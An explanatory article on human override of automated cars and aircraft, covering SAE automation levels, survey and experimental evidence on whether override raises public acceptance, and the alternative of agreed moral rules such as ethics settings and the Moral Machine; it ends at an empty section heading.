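# Human Override of Automated Vehicles and Aircraft and Public Acceptance of Machine Control

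## What it means for a human to override an automated vehicle or aircraft

A person overrides an automated vehicle or aircraft when, on their own initiative, they cancel or replace what it is doing. A driver who pulls the wheel against a lane-keeping system overrides it, and so does a pilot who disconnects an autopilot. Many people say they would travel in a self-driving car or an automated aircraft only if a human could take control. Others think that how the machine behaves matters more than whether it has manual controls, and that a car or aircraft deserves trust if it follows rules that society has agreed on.

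Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot shows what taking control can involve. The Czech motoring site Auto.cz, in *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*, reports that Mercedes sold the system in Germany from May 2022, at first for dense traffic at up to 60 km/h and later for speeds up to 95 km/h. While it drove, the person behind the wheel could do other things, but had to take over when the system signalled. Suppose the car approaches roadworks at 95 km/h while the driver is reading her mail, and the system signals her to take over. For every ten seconds she spends looking up, making sense of the road and finding the wheel, the car covers about 260 metres.

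A driver who takes control in response to a takeover request, the automation's signal for a human to resume driving, has not overridden the automation. She would have overridden it if she had looked up a minute earlier, disliked how close the car was to a lorry, and braked. Her hands and feet do much the same in both cases, but she initiates an override herself, which means she must already have been watching.

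### Five things that people call human control

SAE International, an engineering association whose vocabulary the United Nations vehicle regulations borrow, strongly discourages loose use of the word "control" in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), because the word has one meaning in law, another in engineering and several more in ordinary talk. Saying that a driver "does not have control" may wrongly suggest that no human has any authority left. People use "control" to describe at least five different acts.

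The simplest kind of override is one a person makes on their own initiative. In Engadget's *Hands-on (and off) with Mercedes-Benz's upcoming MB.Drive Assist Pro system*, the reviewer was riding hands-free on a Californian motorway when the car failed to detect another vehicle approaching fast in the left lane and began to move into its path. He grabbed the wheel and the car did not resist, though it often took 10 to 20 seconds after an override before he could let go again. An override therefore does not have to switch the automation off. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers cars that keep their lane without supervision, defines an override as a driver's input that takes priority "while the system is still active". The usage is not settled, however. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) lists a British proposal of May 2026 to replace "override" with "deactivate" in the regulation's introduction.

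Answering a takeover request requires what SAE International calls receptivity, which it distinguishes from monitoring. For example, a person can hear a fire alarm and react without having been watching it. The fallback user, who must answer takeover requests, has to be receptive but does not have to monitor. The distinction is less clear when something breaks that the automation does not check. If a front tyre bursts, SAE expects the fallback user to feel the car pull to one side and step in, even without a takeover request.

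A passenger may also be able to stop an automated vehicle without driving it. SAE International describes an emergency lever that a passenger could use to demand a stop in a vehicle that has no place for a driver. The automation would then carry out the manoeuvre without the passenger's input, pulling onto the shoulder if there was one or otherwise halting in its path.

A person who is not in the car can intervene in one of two roles. A remote assistant gives the vehicle information or advice while the automation keeps driving. In one of SAE's examples, a car stops in front of an object too large to drive over, and the assistant sees through the car's cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. A remote driver brakes and steers in real time and can overrule the automation.

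Finally, a person can refuse to switch the automation on. This is the only form of control that remains at every level of automation, and people easily overlook it because it happens before anything else does. The owner of a private car makes this choice, but the company makes it for a driverless taxi, and the customer can only choose another form of transport. A pedestrian crossing in front of the taxi has none of the five forms of control.

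### The SAE levels and operating conditions

The division of labour between human and machine affects which of these acts a person can perform and which the design depends on. SAE International sorts that division into six levels, based on who steers and controls speed, who watches the road and responds to it, and who deals with the situation when the automation can no longer cope.

| Level and SAE name | What the system does | What the person does | Example |
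|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Warns, or steps in for a moment | Drives | A car with automatic emergency braking |
| 1, driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest and supervises | Cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead |
| 2, partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and supervises at all times | The hands-free motorway system in the Engadget test |
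| 3, conditional driving automation | Does all the driving under set conditions | May look away, but takes over on request | Drive Pilot |
| 4, high driving automation | Does all the driving under set conditions and copes with its own failures | Rides as a passenger | A driverless taxi that serves one part of a city |
| 5, full driving automation | Drives wherever a typical human driver could | Rides as a passenger | A car that its owner could send to any airport to fetch the family (nobody sells one) |

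The wide gap is between Level 2, which manufacturers usually market as driver assistance, and Level 3. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the SAE terms, distinguishes them with a quick test: if you are expected to pay attention, you are still driving, even if the car is steering.

The levels describe what a manufacturer intends a feature to do, so no test can establish them. Misuse does not change them either. SAE International points out that a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep at the wheel is still the fallback user. Each level applies to a feature, so one car may offer cruise control at Level 1, a traffic-jam system at Level 3 and automated parking at Level 4. The levels do not rank tasks by difficulty. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 on enclosed tracks for decades, a much easier task than a Level 3 car faces on open roads in bad weather.

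The shuttle's task is easier because of its operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and times of day for which its designers built it. Level 3 and 4 systems will not engage outside this domain, and leaving it is a common reason for a takeover request. Drive Pilot's domain was too narrow. Mercedes' chief technology officer, Jörg Burzer, has conceded that the system came too early, and the company left it out of its updated S-Class in 2026, citing weak demand and high production costs. BMW has also dropped Level 3 for now, according to Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*. Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* reports that Mercedes will skip Level 3 and go on to Level 4, whereas Auto.cz reports that a new Level 3 version for speeds up to 130 km/h is still in development. Meanwhile, Mercedes is focusing on a Level 2 system that also helps on city streets, and its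 safety depends on drivers who keep watching and override it when they see a mistake.

The right to override also shrinks at higher levels of automation. Under SAE International's scheme, the automation at Levels 1 to 3 gives up control as soon as the person asks. At Level 3 it must do so because the fallback user may notice a fault that the system has missed, such as a broken suspension part. At Levels 4 and 5, designers may let the automation delay the handover, or provide no way to take over, because a human taking the wheel could raise the risk of a crash. SAE gives the example of a fast convoy of closely spaced cars. A passenger who wants to drive may have to wait until the automation has steered the car out of the convoy, since a human driver might not be able to hold such a small gap safely.

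### How an autopilot differs from a self-driving system

SAE's scale covers only road vehicles, and an aircraft autopilot does not fit neatly into it. An autopilot flies towards targets the crew have chosen, such as a heading, an altitude or a complete route, and on many airliners it can land the aircraft on a suitably equipped runway. But pilots, air traffic controllers and separate warning systems still look out for other aircraft, storms and high ground, and the pilots monitor the autopilot and can disconnect it. A self-driving system at Level 3 or above, by contrast, has to detect and respond to everything on the road that matters.

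An aircraft autopilot comes closest to Level 2 in how it divides work between human and machine. Tesla's use of the name is therefore more apt than it may sound, since the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* classes Tesla Autopilot as a Level 2 system. The comparison is limited, however, because a crew at cruising altitude often has far longer to sort out a fault than a driver has on a motorway, and the crew have trained for it.

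It also matters who holds the override. In a private car, the person who can take the wheel is usually the one deciding whether to travel in it. Airline passengers have never had an override and rely on two pilots who do. Some airliners limit even the pilots' authority through flight envelope protection, software that restricts any command, including a pilot's own, that would stall, overspeed or overstress the aircraft. "A human can take control" may therefore mean that the traveler can or that somebody competent can, and an argument for one does not necessarily support the other.

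### Three claims for override

People who defend override tend to conflate three claims. The first is that override makes people willing to use, ride in, buy or permit the system, which is what acceptance means here. The second is that it makes machine control morally legitimate, because a person who can step in keeps a choice and can answer for the outcome. The third is that it makes travel safer.

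One of these claims can be true of an override when the others are false. Imagine a driverless taxi with a red stop button that is not connected to anything. More people may get in if they believe the button works, so the claim about willingness could be true, but the ride is no safer and the deception makes the taxi less legitimate. The SAE convoy is roughly the reverse case, because making a passenger wait for the wheel may well be safer but may also put some people off.

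They also call for different evidence. Willingness can be measured by surveys and by what people buy. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety asked American drivers which level of automation they would be most comfortable owning if cost were no barrier. From 2019 to 2025, Levels 2 and 3 were the most popular choices, each chosen by between a fifth and roughly a quarter of drivers. That fits the idea that people want to be able to take over, but the levels also differ in many other ways. A cleaner test would offer people the same system with and without an override.

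Surveys cannot settle whether automated control is legitimate, since a practice can be popular and wrong. Automated vehicles also impose risks on people outside them. A driver's power to take the wheel may show that she has consented to her own risk, but not that the cyclist beside her has consented to his.

Safety depends on a balance that a little arithmetic makes clear. Let *e* be the share of situations in which the automation would make a dangerous mistake, *c* the share of those mistakes that the human catches and repairs, and *s* the share of all other situations in which the human steps in and turns a safe outcome into a dangerous one. If all mistakes are equally grave, the override improves safety only when

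*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *s*.

Suppose, for illustration, that the automation errs once in 10,000 situations and the human catches half of the errors. The override then prevents more errors than it causes only if the human introduces an error in fewer than about one in 20,000 of the other situations. If the automation becomes ten times more reliable and the human still catches half of its errors, the human must be ten times less likely to introduce one for the override to remain worthwhile. The share of errors the human catches may also fall as automation improves. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), on driver assistance, warns that drivers tend to trust a better system more and supervise it less. The case for overrides therefore weakens as automation improves, unless people also become better supervisors, though this does not show that overrides do harm.

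### Agreed rules instead of an override

The rival condition does not require an override. It allows a machine to act on its own as long as it follows moral rules that society has agreed on, whether through a legislature, a public commission or some other procedure. Such rules might set how much extra risk a car may impose on its passengers to spare a pedestrian, or how much room it must leave a cyclist. An advantage of this view is that cyclists and pedestrians, who cannot override the car, can help make the rules.

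The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping tries to combine binding rules with a driver override, at least for traffic rules if not for moral ones. It requires the activated system to obey the traffic rules of the country it is in, and its introduction also promises the driver an override at any time. But such a rule protects other people only if it holds when the driver would prefer that it did not. For example, an agreed rule might require a car that comes round a bend and finds a stopped lorry in its lane to brake hard and never swerve onto a footway with people on it. A driver with a working override can still swerve, which may save her from a bad collision but harm the people on the footway. The regulation on driver assistance already makes this distinction for ordinary traffic law. Designers must aim for compliance with the traffic rules when the system initiates a manoeuvre,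 but when the driver initiates one, the system helps to carry it out without ensuring that it is legal.

However, a driver may override a system without objecting to its rules. The Engadget reviewer's system had not detected a faster car, and his override followed the rule against pulling into such a car's path. Agreeing on rules does not prevent this kind of failure, because a machine can apply a good rule to a false picture of the road. If designers remove the override to stop drivers from exempting themselves from the rules, drivers also can no longer correct for what the sensors missed.

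Designers cannot reliably block overrides that break the agreed rules while allowing those that correct the car's mistakes, because a sharp pull on the wheel looks much the same in both cases. Software that could reliably recognise a correction would rarely have needed it. That leaves letting people override the car and holding them to the agreed rules afterwards, as traffic law already does with human drivers. The rules would still be the standard for blame, but pedestrians would have no guarantee that the car will follow them.

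## Whether people accept automation more readily when they can take control

In February and March 2026, the TBD National Center, a transport research centre at the University of Texas, surveyed 8,567 American adults about self-driving cars. Batur and Pendyala report in *America Meets the Self-Driving Car* that 74% want to be able to take manual control if something goes wrong. Only 24.7% would feel comfortable riding alone in a self-driving car, and about 7% had ever ridden in one.

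The two percentages are not enough to tell whether people feel uncomfortable because they could not take over. Since 74 and 24.7 add up to just under 100, it is possible that nobody who felt comfortable wanted an override, and equally possible that everybody who felt comfortable wanted one. In the first case, the override may be a condition for getting in, while in the second it is more like a spare wheel, which most drivers want but few would cancel a journey without. Respondents could also agree without accepting any trade-off, because the statement, as Batur and Pendyala summarise it, did not attach a higher fare or a greater risk of a crash to the override.

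The same survey gives some support to the rival condition, that machines should follow rules society has agreed on. An equal share of respondents, about three in four, believe communities should have a say in how transport uses AI. That is vaguer than agreeing on how a car should treat a cyclist, and may mean little more than that they want a vote on where driverless taxis operate. The answers about crossing the road are more specific. Roughly one in four respondents said they would more willingly cross in front of a self-driving car than a human-driven one, because they trust its programming to make it stop. Pedestrians cannot override the car, so these people are relying entirely on a rule.

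### Which level of automation drivers prefer

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety has asked American drivers the same questions about automation levels every year since 2019. Its researchers showed respondents a video explaining the levels, then counted only licensed drivers who said they understood at least some of the technology. Level 2 had become significantly more popular by 2025, while the popularity of the other levels had not changed significantly. Drivers also came to trust Level 2 more to avoid a crash, while their trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell.

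A wish to keep an override would explain this pattern, but drivers may instead prefer what they know, since most newer cars already have the functions that make up Level 2. The foundation suggests that press coverage of robotaxis driving past stopped school buses and making illegal U-turns may also have raised doubts about the higher levels. The survey does not isolate the effect of an override, because it defines Level 4 as a car whose driver "is not expected to take control", without specifying whether the driver could.

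The foundation found 316 drivers who had named a preferred level of automation in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025. Of those who first chose Level 4 or 5, about 57% later chose a lower level. This alone proves little, because people near the top of a scale have more room to move down than up, and about half of those who started at Level 0 or 1 moved up. The net change is more informative. The foundation's figures imply that the share choosing Level 4 or 5 fell from about 34% to about 25%, while Level 2 rose from 24% to about 32% and Level 3 slipped slightly. Overall, preferences shifted towards Level 2, where drivers must supervise the car, rather than Level 3, where they can look away until the car alerts them to take over. The group is small, and the foundation warns that it may not represent the country.

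When the foundation asked drivers in 2025 what worried them, the most common answer at every level of automation was that the technology might malfunction. At Level 2, 47% were very or extremely concerned about this, compared with 81% at Level 5. A lack of driving control worried 33% at Level 2, fewer than worried about cost, over-reliance, data privacy or hacking. That ranking is weak evidence about more automated cars, since a Level 2 driver keeps control. But the fear of malfunction fits the Texas survey, whose respondents wanted manual control "if something goes wrong". Many people may want an override in case the technology fails, without particularly wanting to drive.

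The foundation also asked drivers how comfortable they would be with full automation in different kinds of transport. They were most comfortable with trains and subways, and that comfort had grown, while comfort with robotaxis, buses, rental cars and their own cars had declined. Passengers have never been able to drive a train, so automating one takes no control away from them. But trains also run on rails and rarely encounter cyclists, which makes them easier to automate.

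The foundation did not ask about aircraft. Airline passengers, like train passengers, have no controls to give up, but an airliner cannot simply stop when its automation fails, as a train can. People who would ride a driverless train may therefore still refuse to board an airliner without pilots. They may also care a great deal whether there are one or two pilots on board, which would reflect how far they trust someone else to override the automation.

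### The polls of 2016

Around 2016, several companies with a stake in the results ran polls about override. Volvo surveyed consumers soon after presenting a design study for driverless cars at the 2015 Los Angeles motor show. According to Digital Trends' *Volvo study says people want to maintain control of driverless cars*, 92% wanted a steering wheel in a driverless car, and a large majority said they should be able to take control at any moment. A Volvo manager concluded that a steering wheel was necessary until people's needs changed. The poll does not establish that, since people often want things in a car that they do not need.

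Kelley Blue Book, a company that publishes car valuations, found in 2016 that 80% of American drivers wanted the option of taking manual control of a driverless car. *American Drivers Still Have Plenty of Concerns About Self-Driving Cars* (Mukherjee, 2016) reports that 64% in the same survey preferred to be in "full control" of their vehicle at all times. Yet nearly 60% said they would buy a car at Level 3 or above, which drives itself at least some of the time, by 2020 if every level were on offer. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them must have preferred full control and also said they would buy such a car, so they were evidently willing to give up some control.

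Level 4, which Mukherjee describes as full autonomy that still allows manual input, was the most popular choice in that survey. In the AAA Foundation's surveys, which defined Level 4 without reference to manual input, Levels 2 and 3 were more popular. Telling people that they can still drive may make a highly automated car much more attractive. But the surveys also differ in their dates, samples and sponsors, so the comparison is only suggestive.

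In a survey of 1,517 people by the consulting firm AlixPartners, 90% wanted a partly automated car in which they could take over if they needed to, and nearly three-quarters supported fully autonomous vehicles (Addady, 2016, *This Is What Most People Really Think of Self-Driving Cars*). In a similar comparison by the University of Michigan's Transportation Research Institute, the figures were 39% and 16%. The partly automated car led by about 15 points in the first survey and 23 in the second, but support for each kind of car differed by more than 50 points between the surveys. Mark Wakefield, who led AlixPartners' automotive practice, attributed the difference between the surveys to how they framed their questions, and said that people like autonomous driving when somebody describes what it can do.

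Most of these figures come from the United States, and attitudes vary elsewhere. VanNieuwkuyk's *Your Next Car Might Drive Better Than You* reports that 36% of consumers in a 2026 survey by the polling company Ipsos considered self-driving cars safe, and that trust ranged from 66% in Thailand to 18% in France. If people want an override because they distrust the car, Thais may want one less than Americans do, but the Ipsos figures do not cover override.

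### Letting people change a machine's answer

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, used a forecasting task to vary people's control over a machine while keeping the machine the same. Participants predicted how 20 real high school students had scored on a standardised maths test, using nine facts about each student, and earned more money for more accurate predictions. They could rely on their own predictions or on those of a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentile points on average.

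In the first study, which 288 people completed, 32% chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, 73% when they could overrule ten of the 20 predictions, and 76% when they could adjust every prediction by up to ten points. Overruling is closer than adjusting to an override in a car, since it lets a person replace the machine's answer completely.

Dietvorst and colleagues then reduced how much people could adjust the model's predictions. Among 816 online participants, 47% chose the model when they could not adjust them, compared with 71% when they could adjust them by up to ten points, 71% by up to five, and 68% by up to two. A two-point adjustment does little to correct a prediction that is 17 points off, so people are unlikely to have valued it for its effect on accuracy. The researchers concluded that people want some control over the result but care much less about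 how much. They acknowledged that a one-point limit might have attracted fewer people.

The limits on adjustment also affected accuracy. In a third study, 818 participants saw how they had done in a first round of predictions, then chose a method for the second.

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error, in percentile points |
|---|---|
| The model's predictions, adjusted by up to ten points | 17.9 |
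| The model's predictions, unchanged | 18.2 |
| The model's predictions, adjusted without limit | 20.3 |
| The participant's own predictions | 24.5 |

Because participants chose their own method, some of these differences may come from who chose which. Still, people with a limited adjustment did about as well as the model, while those with unlimited freedom did worse. A limit caps the harm a person can do by overriding the machine when it was right. If the same holds in vehicles, designers might gain much of the acceptance that an override brings by giving passengers lesser controls instead, such as a choice of following distance or a button to request that the car pull over. This would remove the risk of a passenger grabbing the wheel, but also her chance to correct a serious mistake.

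People who had once had some control were also more willing to do without it. Of those who had been able to adjust the model in the first round, 30% chose to use it unaltered in the second, compared with 12% of those who had not. The researchers note that the difference may also have arisen because people who could not adjust the model made no predictions in the first round, and so had not learned how inaccurate their own predictions were.

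There are good reasons not to apply these percentages to cars. The forecasters had time to consider each prediction, and they risked losing a few dollars at most. They never had to intervene within two seconds, and their mistakes affected no one else. The experiment tested whether people choose a machine they can correct, but not whether they could correct a car in time.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often prefer algorithmic to human judgment, and point to everyday reliance on spell-checkers, travel search engines and film recommendations. But users can ignore the advice of all these tools, which fits the finding that people readily use a machine whose answer they can change.

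*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes a driving simulator experiment in which participants drove by themselves, steered together with the automation through the same wheel, and took turns with it. After each automated drive they rated, from 1 to 10, whether they had felt sufficient control and whether they had trusted the car. These ratings can differ, because a driver may feel fully in control of a car that she does not trust. But every version of the experiment left the participants some control, so it cannot show whether they would have accepted a car without any.

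### Whether a machine may make the decision at all

A person may be willing to use a machine and still think it wrong for the machine to decide. Bigman and Gray measured the second attitude in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*. This attitude bears on whether an override makes machine control legitimate. In their driving study, 242 people from the United States and Canada read that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions. Half then read that a human driver would make these decisions in a new car model, and half that an autonomous computer program would. On a five-point scale of how permissible this was, the average rating was 4.33 for the human driver and 2.80 for the program.

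People seem to prefer human decision-makers for reasons beyond expecting a machine to decide badly. Bigman and Gray tested this with stories in which a human and a machine made the same decision with the same outcome. In one, a doctor or a computer system decides to operate on a child who will probably be paralysed without the operation, which carries a 5% risk of killing him. Even when the operation succeeded, participants rated the doctor's role higher (3.43) than the computer's (2.71).

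In a further study, 100 people could choose who should decide about the operation. Four chose the computer, 32 chose the doctor, and 64 chose the doctor after receiving the computer's recommendation. The last arrangement resembles an airliner, where the pilots can override the automation but the passengers cannot. The result suggests that many people are satisfied if someone else can override the computer, at least in a hospital. Bigman and Gray advise caution with this result, which comes from a single small sample.

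Some people also distrust machines that only give advice. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* cites four studies by Myers and Everett (2025), with 2,604 participants. Participants expected artificial moral advisers to be more utilitarian than human ones, meaning more likely to judge an action only by its total benefit and harm, and they distrusted advisers that reasoned this way. Leaving the final decision to a human may therefore not reassure people who distrust the machine advising that human.

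A better safety record can also make people more willing to accept automation, but apparently only if they can compare it with the alternative. When the doctor and the computer both had a success rate of 75%, 7% of participants chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95% and the doctor's still 75%, 72% chose it. But when each participant read about only one of them and rated how permissible its role was, the higher success rate made no significant difference. Polls about self-driving cars in general don't show people the crash rates of driverless and human-driven cars side by side, so they may understate how well a good safety record could substitute for an override.

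### Why control might matter to people

Perceived control is a person's belief that they can influence what happens, whether or not they really can. *I don't like things where I do not have control* (Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano, 2025) is an online study of trust in automated vehicles whose title expresses the desire for control. The forecasting experiments support perceived control as an explanation for acceptance, since a nearly useless adjustment attracted almost as many people as a larger one. The effect also occurs with human forecasters. In a supplementary study, Dietvorst and colleagues found that the power to adjust forecasts raised the share of people who accepted them from 21% to 41% when the forecasts came from another person, and from 46% to 69% when they came from a model. So a passenger who wants to be able to override an automated vehicle may want the same power over a human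 driver.

One reason people may accept automation more readily when they can override it is how they think about mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues cite Einhorn's (1986) suggestion that people believe an algorithm is bound to err but think humans can be perfect. If this is right, an override appeals to people because it seems to let them avoid an otherwise certain error. They would then want one even in a very safe car, as long as they knew the car was not perfect.

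Overconfidence in one's own driving is another proposed cause. A driver who thinks she is better than the automation has a reason to keep the wheel. The forecasters made a similar misjudgment, as most of those who could not adjust the model preferred their own predictions and lost money as a result. But overconfidence does not explain why being able to adjust the model by two points was nearly as attractive as ten, since someone sure she knew better would have wanted more room. Overconfidence could still play a larger part in driving, which people have practised for years, than in predicting maths scores.

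Finally, people may want a human in control so that there is somebody to blame. In law and ordinary opinion, people are usually held responsible only if they can think and choose, and Bigman and Gray found that participants thought the computers had much less of these abilities than the humans. In several of the studies, this difference statistically accounted for most or all of the gap in permissibility, though that does not prove it caused the gap. When the researchers gave a computer an expressive voice and had it describe its emotions, participants credited it with more feeling but did not find it significantly more acceptable as a decision-maker. Blame also does not easily explain why people still preferred the doctor when the operation succeeded and nobody had done anything wrong.

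Wanting somebody to blame also need not lead people to want an override. In the Volvo survey, 81% said that manufacturers, not individuals, should take responsibility when a driverless car crashes, and 92% wanted a steering wheel, so at least 73% wanted both. These people want to be able to intervene without having to answer for the result, so the argument that an override makes a person answerable for what the car does would not appeal to them much.

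### A car that overrides its driver

If people cared most about having the final say, they should dislike a car that can overrule them. Maurer, Erbach and colleagues tested such a car in a simulator at the engineering company Bosch for *Designing a Guardian Angel*. The 24 participants came from Bosch and a nearby university of applied sciences, and all but one described themselves as very interested in technology. They drove manually while the automation monitored the road.

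On one route, a police car crossed at high speed just as participants pulled away from a junction, and the automation braked and steered to avoid it. On the other, the researchers had participants take a photograph and write a message on a smartphone so that they missed a road sign, and the automation braked hard and made the turn for them. On each route, half the participants heard only beeps and the other half heard a spoken explanation.

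After the drives, 23 of the 24 participants wanted a car that would overrule them to prevent a crash. The other, who had heard beeps, thought he had the situation under control. Another participant told the car it was lying when it gave a spoken explanation, but everyone who heard that explanation in the dangerous situation wanted the system in their own car. Opinions were mixed about being overruled to avoid a missed turn and a detour, and some participants had steered or braked against the automation while it was making the turn.

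The researchers then asked about responsibility and trust in more abstract terms. Only eight participants were now willing to hand control to the car in critical situations, ten said it depended on the situation, and six wanted to drive without automation. Maurer and colleagues take this as a sign that people have not yet settled on the driver's role in an automated car. Another possible explanation is that the simulated car took control for only a few seconds, while participants answering the abstract question may have imagined a car that takes over permanently and leaves the driver to bear the consequences.

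In some surveys, more than nine out of ten respondents have never ridden in a self-driving car. Someone imagining such a ride may insist on having a steering wheel that she would hardly miss after a few trips, so what passengers of driverless taxis do is better evidence than what other people expect to do. The simulator study had only 24 participants, and its car intervened only when it was right to. In the same questionnaire, 14 participants said they would stop using an automated system that had behaved erratically and only two said they would carry on, so a single needless emergency stop might have ended their acceptance of the car.

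## Moral rules agreed by society as an alternative to individual override

People may accept a car they cannot override if they helped decide the rules it follows. For such rules to replace an override, people have to agree on them and still support them when the rules work against them. Surveys about self-driving cars suggest that agreement, at least in broad terms, is easier to achieve than this continued support.

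### Cars that people approve of but would not buy

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys conducted in the United States between June and November 2015. Participants read about a self-driving car that cannot avoid killing somebody and may have to choose between the pedestrians ahead and its own passenger. The researchers call a car utilitarian if it is programmed to minimize deaths, even when that means killing the passenger.

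In the first survey, of 182 people, 76% judged it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. On a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), the median answer was 85. Approval depended on how many lives were at stake. Only 23% of participants in the second survey would sacrifice the passenger for a single pedestrian. Approval also weakened when people in the third survey imagined a relative in the car beside them, but the average stayed above the midpoint of the scale.

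The same people were much less keen to own such a car. The third survey also asked its 259 participants to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely they would be to buy each kind. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them and their relative. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. The car that would kill its passenger to save ten pedestrians received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for how comfortable people were with others having it, but 33 for their willingness to buy it.

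A law that bound every car would spare buyers from being the only ones to make the sacrifice, but participants disliked that too. In the fifth survey, agreement with legally enforcing the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint in every scenario, although it was higher for machines than for human drivers. In the sixth, 393 people rated how likely they were to buy a self-driving car, and the median rating fell from 59 without such a law to 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that if self-driving cars prevent many crashes of all kinds, a law that saves some pedestrians but puts off buyers could lead to more deaths than it prevents.

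These results count against the proposal, though less heavily than the gap between 59 and 21 suggests. The participants were recruited through a website for small online jobs and paid 25 cents each. They may not represent the country, and they were not actually buying a car. Bonnefon and colleagues think opinion could shift as the public debate continues. The surveys also described a government imposing the rule and did not ask participants to help decide it. Participants had called the sacrifice moral, but that does not mean they had agreed to live under a rule requiring it.

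### How an override undoes an agreed rule

In a hypothetical town of 100,000 people, everyone rides in self-driving cars and everyone walks equally often. Ten times a year, an unrealistically high number chosen for easy arithmetic, a car comes upon five pedestrians with no room to stop. It can either hit them or swerve into a wall and kill its only passenger. Ten people die each year if every car follows an agreed rule to swerve, compared with 50 if every car protects its passenger. Since each resident is as likely as any other to be in the car or on the crossing, the rule cuts everyone's yearly risk of dying this way from 50 in 100,000 to 10 in 100,000.

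If riders also have an override that works in time, a resident's yearly risk of death depends on what she and everyone else would do with it.

| | Everyone else keeps to the rule | Everyone else overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps to the rule | 10 | 60 |
| She overrides it | 0 | 50 |

Whatever the others do, she lowers her own risk by 10 in 100,000 if she overrides, because she removes the danger she faces as a passenger. Her danger as a pedestrian depends on other people's cars. If everybody overrides for this reason, everyone in the town faces a risk of 50 in 100,000, five times the risk under the rule. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Bonnefon and colleagues see the same structure in their surveys, where people want others to buy the self-sacrificing car.

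The timing of an override makes the problem worse. When the residents vote on the rule, none of them knows whether she will one day be in the car or on the crossing, and the rule is good for all of them. In an emergency, the passenger knows that she will die if she keeps to the rule and survive if she does not, so she may grab the wheel even though she voted for the rule sincerely.

However, the table's figures hold only if passengers can react in time, and in a sudden emergency few would. If riders managed to override in a quarter of the town's emergencies, 20 people would die each year instead of 10. If they never managed it, the override would make no difference in this example. Society could also forbid overrides in certain situations, much as airline pilots must obey their collision-avoidance system. But the threat of a penalty would do little to deter a passenger who expects to die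 if she does nothing.

### A fixed ethics setting or an adjustable one

Designers could let people choose how their car behaves before they set off, instead of letting them take over while it is driving. In *The Ethical Knob* (2017), the legal scholars Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor imagine a control that lets the user choose whose safety the car puts first if it cannot avoid a crash. The settings range from favouring other people, through treating all lives equally, to favouring the passengers. The manufacturer only carries out the choice, so more of the moral responsibility rests with the user.

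In *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting* (2017), Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue against leaving this choice to individuals. They expect that personal settings would most likely lead to a prisoner's dilemma. They conclude that a single compulsory setting is in everyone's interest, including that of people who would rather not ride in a car that might sacrifice them. If each resident of the town could choose a setting that protected the passenger, the table would be the same, with "chooses the selfish setting" in place of "overrides".

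An adjustable setting has an advantage over an override because the rider chooses calmly and the car can record the choice, so society can put a price on it. In the town, the selfish setting lowers the owner's yearly risk by 10 in 100,000 and raises the combined risk to pedestrians by 50 in 100,000. If everybody values a life at ten million dollars, the setting is worth $1,000 a year to the owner and does $5,000 of harm. An owner whose insurance premium included that harm would be better off following the common rule. A rich owner might pay anyway, and the pedestrians would bear the extra risk without having agreed to it.

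An adjustable setting makes little sense in a driverless taxi unless the operator is willing to let each customer decide how much danger the taxi poses to pedestrians. Someone must decide what a compulsory setting should be, and the obvious candidates are the public and a body of experts.

### The Moral Machine

The largest attempt to ask the public is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers opened at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2016. Edmond Awad and colleagues published its results in 2018. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) describes how it worked. Each visitor saw 13 randomly chosen dilemmas and decided which of two groups should die when a self-driving car could not avoid killing one of them. The groups differed in features such as age, number and whether they were crossing legally. About 2.3 million people in 233 countries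 and territories made almost 40 million such decisions.

The researchers then calculated how much each feature changed a character's chance of being spared. An effect of 0.58 for people over pets means the probability of sparing people was 0.58 higher than the probability of sparing pets.

| Whom participants preferred to spare | Effect |
|---|---|
| People over pets | 0.58 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 |
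| Younger people over older | 0.49 |
| Pedestrians crossing legally over jaywalkers | 0.35 |
| People of higher social status over lower | 0.35 |
| Fit people over unfit | 0.16 |
| Women over men | 0.12 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 |
| Those whom the car spares by keeping its course, over those it spares by swerving | 0.06 |

Visitors to the website only slightly favoured pedestrians over passengers when judging strangers seen from above. This result matters most for override because passengers are the people who might want to override the car. Bonnefon's prospective buyers strongly preferred a car that protected them, so people seem to judge passengers differently when they imagine being one.

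Awad and colleagues also grouped countries into three clusters based on participants' answers. The Western cluster includes North America and many European countries, the Eastern cluster many countries of the Far East, and the Southern cluster Latin America and countries with French influence. Participants in the Eastern cluster gave much less weight to sparing the young. The preference for sparing people of high status was linked to a country's level of economic inequality. The researchers concluded that policymakers should at least know about such differences if they want the public to accept their rules.

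### From preferences to rules

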